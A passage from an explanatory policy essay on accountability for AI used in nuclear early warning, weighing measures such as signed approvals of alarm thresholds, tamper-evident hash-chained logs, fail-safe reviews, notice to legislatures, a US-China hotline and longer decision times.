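| Protected logs | Accountability gap | Damage if they leak | That nobody altered them later |
| Independent fail-safe review | Active responsibility gap | Outsiders see secrets | That a review took place |
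| Notice to a legislature | Public accountability gap | More people know secrets | That a committee published a finding |
| Shared definition of human control | Rivals' uncertainty | Less freedom to automate | The wording, but not the practice |
| Incident hotline | Rivals' uncertainty | May reveal a weakness | That a message arrived |
| Longer decision time | Active responsibility gap | Some missiles may be lost | Physical changes only |

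They can make unforeseeable errors rarer and make it harder to pass off a foreseeable error as unforeseeable, but none of them can close a responsibility gap.

### A signature on the threshold

In the false-warning case, nobody was assigned to answer for the alarm threshold. A government could assign one official to do so. The official would sign an approval that records the model's version, its threshold, the expected number of false alarms a year, the kinds of events missing from its tests, and the people allowed to change its settings. The approval would expire on a fixed date or whenever the developer changed the model.

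The United States already does something similar for warheads. Every year the directors of its three nuclear weapons laboratories each write a letter giving their personal assessment of the weapons in their care, and the government must pass the letters to the President and Congress unaltered. A Pentagon directive also requires named senior offices to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it doesn't cover software that only advises a person.

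The main drawback is that testing and approval delay updates. If they took six weeks and the developer released a new version every month, officers would always be working with an outdated model. It would be even harder to hold back an urgent repair for that long. The official could approve a few settings in advance, one for quiet periods and another for a crisis, so that nobody would have to choose a threshold in the middle of an alarm.

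Filler supports the reasoning behind this, arguing that when events move too fast for people to intervene, responsibility shifts to those who designed the system, set its limits and authorised its use. But a signature could turn the official into a scapegoat. A junior officer whose superiors expect quick approval is in no better position than the Patriot crew. The person who signs needs the rank and budget to refuse, and should not belong to the office whose programme a refusal would delay.

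The approval can stay secret, so this measure reveals little but also does little to reassure a rival. A government could publish the title of the post and what its holder must check, while keeping the threshold classified.

### Logs, and Filler's warning

An official who signs can be questioned properly only if records survive. Investigators would need the records required to replay the warning, as well as records of what appeared on the officer's screen and when the officer responded.

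Secret records are easy to alter, since few people know what they originally contained. Some protection comes from a *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. If each entry in a log includes the hash of the entry before it, anyone who alters an old entry must recalculate every later hash to hide the change. The warning centre can send the newest hash to an outside body each day. That body learns nothing about the log's contents, but it can later detect whether someone has rewritten the log.

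This could also make a state's records more persuasive to a rival. State A could deposit the hashes of its log with a neutral country and, after an accident, show State B the relevant part of the log. State B would then know that nobody had invented those entries afterwards, but not whether the log was complete or whether State A had prepared false entries before a deliberate attack.

Filler warns against confusing a traceable decision with an accountable one. A log can show how a system reached its output, but accountability requires a person who must answer for the result. He thinks AI may make decisions easier to trace than human judgement under stress, which has always been opaque. But he fears that leaders will use confidence scores and approval procedures as a "moral car wash", so that a killing feels technically authorised and nobody feels responsible for it. Even a perfect log could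 be used this way if people could cite it without having to defend the decisions in it.

Military officials have a serious objection to keeping and sharing such records. An enemy who learned a model's threshold might design an attack to stay just below it, or, knowing which reflections cause false alarms, might create them to exhaust the officers or provoke a mistake. The log would be a valuable target for spies even if the government never meant to release it.

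The American record from 1980 weakens the objection somewhat. Hart and Goldwater published the technical cause of the June alarms within months, but NORAD had already changed its test messages by then. A weakness in a learned model may be harder to remove, and a later version may share it. Delaying publication while a known weakness remains would be reasonable, as long as an independent body inside the government can see the evidence at once and set a date for reviewing the delay. Otherwise, the people who approved the model could keep their own mistake secret.

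### Fail-safe reviews

A *fail-safe review* is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how a country might use its nuclear weapons by accident or without authorization. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams, proposes that all nuclear-armed states carry out these reviews and extend them to AI. Williams argues that promises of human control over a launch are not enough when AI may already have shaped the intelligence, the warning and the options a leader sees.

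She points out that earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that tests can validate them and that human judgement is central. AI may undermine all three assumptions. The people who build advanced models rarely understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the models, so a review team would need both groups.

The former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick led an American review of this kind in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in its defence act for 2022. Most of the findings are secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell what these reviews achieved.

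A modern review could start by listing every place where AI affects nuclear warning or targeting, including intelligence systems outside NC3. Reviewers could then trace how an error might spread from one to another, for instance by asking who would notice if a chatbot's false finding reached a briefing for the President. They could also count how often officers reject false warnings planted in exercises, although a small number of exercises would show little. Even if officers rejected all of 20 planted warnings, the rate at which they accept such warnings could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

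Reviews happen before a crisis, so they add little delay during one. But they pose a serious risk to secrecy, because reviewers need access to compartments of classified information that the military normally keeps apart, and a single leak could reveal how those compartments fit together. A rival could learn that a review had taken place but not whether the government had acted on its findings.

This proposal helps most with the active responsibility gap, because it requires someone to look for dangers before a failure. It helps less with accountability unless a named official must accept each recommendation or give reasons for rejecting it. GAO's 1978 warning about NORAD's computer programme did not prevent the false alarms that followed.

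### Telling the legislature

Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. In the notice, the government would confirm that it had identified the responsible unit and commander and weighed the likely harm, and would describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee would not receive the underlying secret evidence, but could question the technical staff in private and publish a censored summary.

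The private questioning is meant to stop officials from sending empty notices. Officials can easily write a false form, but witnesses find it harder to keep a false story consistent when legislators ask who examined the record and what they considered. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly. Studies of oversight also suggest that legislators prefer to wait for someone to report a problem, because looking for problems takes time and wins few votes.

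The larger obstacle is legal. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often also bar them from information about particular current operations. A rule for nuclear AI might partly avoid this barrier, since approving a warning model is closer to a long-term purchase than to an operation. But it would need a different trigger, because the proposal covers offensive weapons and excludes purely defensive tools, and a military would call early warning defensive.

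Notification would not slow a response to an attack, since it comes after the approval. It would give more people access to secrets, though a committee could learn that a model produces one false alarm a year without learning how to cause one. A rule also needs consequences for ignoring it, or the notices may end up like the quarterly reports that Congress recommended after NORAD's false alarms.

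Notifying the legislature helps a country's own citizens more than it helps rival states. Chinese officials could read a published American finding, but according to Malik and colleagues, no Chinese institution has a comparable mandate, so the United States would get nothing similar in return. A democracy could still adopt the rule alone, because its main purpose is to make the government explain itself at home.

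### A definition and a hotline

Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang have proposed rules for the United States and China. According to The Straits Times, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Jiang would also forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons.

Jiang wants a shared definition of human control, which negotiators could test on invented cases, such as an officer who has 30 seconds and one merged alarm. If American officials called that human control and Chinese officials did not, they would discover the disagreement before a crisis. An agreed definition would at least let each side recognise a broken promise if it found evidence of one. It would also limit what both could automate. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

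Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the response for an attack. The first country could call to explain that the action was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. War on the Rocks traces such links to 1963, when Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They used it during the Middle Eastern wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2016, President Obama used a link of this kind to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

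A little-known 1971 agreement is closer to the present problem. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or there were signs of interference with those systems, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty was in force in September 1983, yet the Soviet Union kept Petrov's alarm secret. Soviet officials could have argued that he had dismissed the warning before it created such a risk. They may also not have wanted to tell their main enemy, in a very tense month, that their new satellites could mistake clouds for missiles.

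A hotline also needs someone to answer it. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects no one in the Chinese system to communicate until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which "may take days if not longer", while a warning officer has minutes. The two governments could reduce the delay by authorising duty officers to send a few prepared messages, such as a notice that a system has malfunctioned and engineers have switched it off.

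A call does not prove that the caller is honest or identify who was at fault. A government that has just apologised to a rival may also be less willing to admit at home what went wrong. The official who approved the system would be useful on the call, because they could say which version was running and whether it was authorised to do what it did.

### More time to decide

Under most of the other measures, a leader might still have only minutes to decide. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would reduce the time pressure itself. In the invented 27-minute timetable, a leader who had ruled out launching before impact would have the entire flight to weigh the warning, instead of five to ten minutes.

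This would change what people can fairly be blamed for. An officer with half an hour and a working radar display has little excuse for forwarding an alarm without checking it. A commander could no longer defend a low threshold by saying there would be no time to recover from a missed attack. The model could make the same error without anyone launching a missile because of it.

If a President waited before ordering a launch, a Russian strike could destroy many of the about 400 missiles that the United States keeps in silos. The United States has more than twice as many warheads on submarines, and those at sea would probably survive. A state with fewer submarines, or one that fears a strike on its leaders, would give up more by waiting. Supporters of prompt launch also argue that an enemy unsure whether the silos will be empty is less likely to attack them.

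Kimball also proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak might stop software from passing a target to a weapon until a person had authorised it. This could work for a clearly defined action, but software could not easily stop a misleading assessment from reaching a leader. Because firebreaks are software settings, they would also be hard for a rival to verify.

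A declared change of launch policy is just as hard to check. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could see whether the other had complied. Physical changes are more convincing. If crews removed warheads from missiles and stored them elsewhere, inspectors could confirm it, and a false alarm could not lead to the launch of those missiles within half an hour. But a state that began to put its warheads back during a crisis would appear to be preparing for war, and its rival might rush to rearm its own missiles first.
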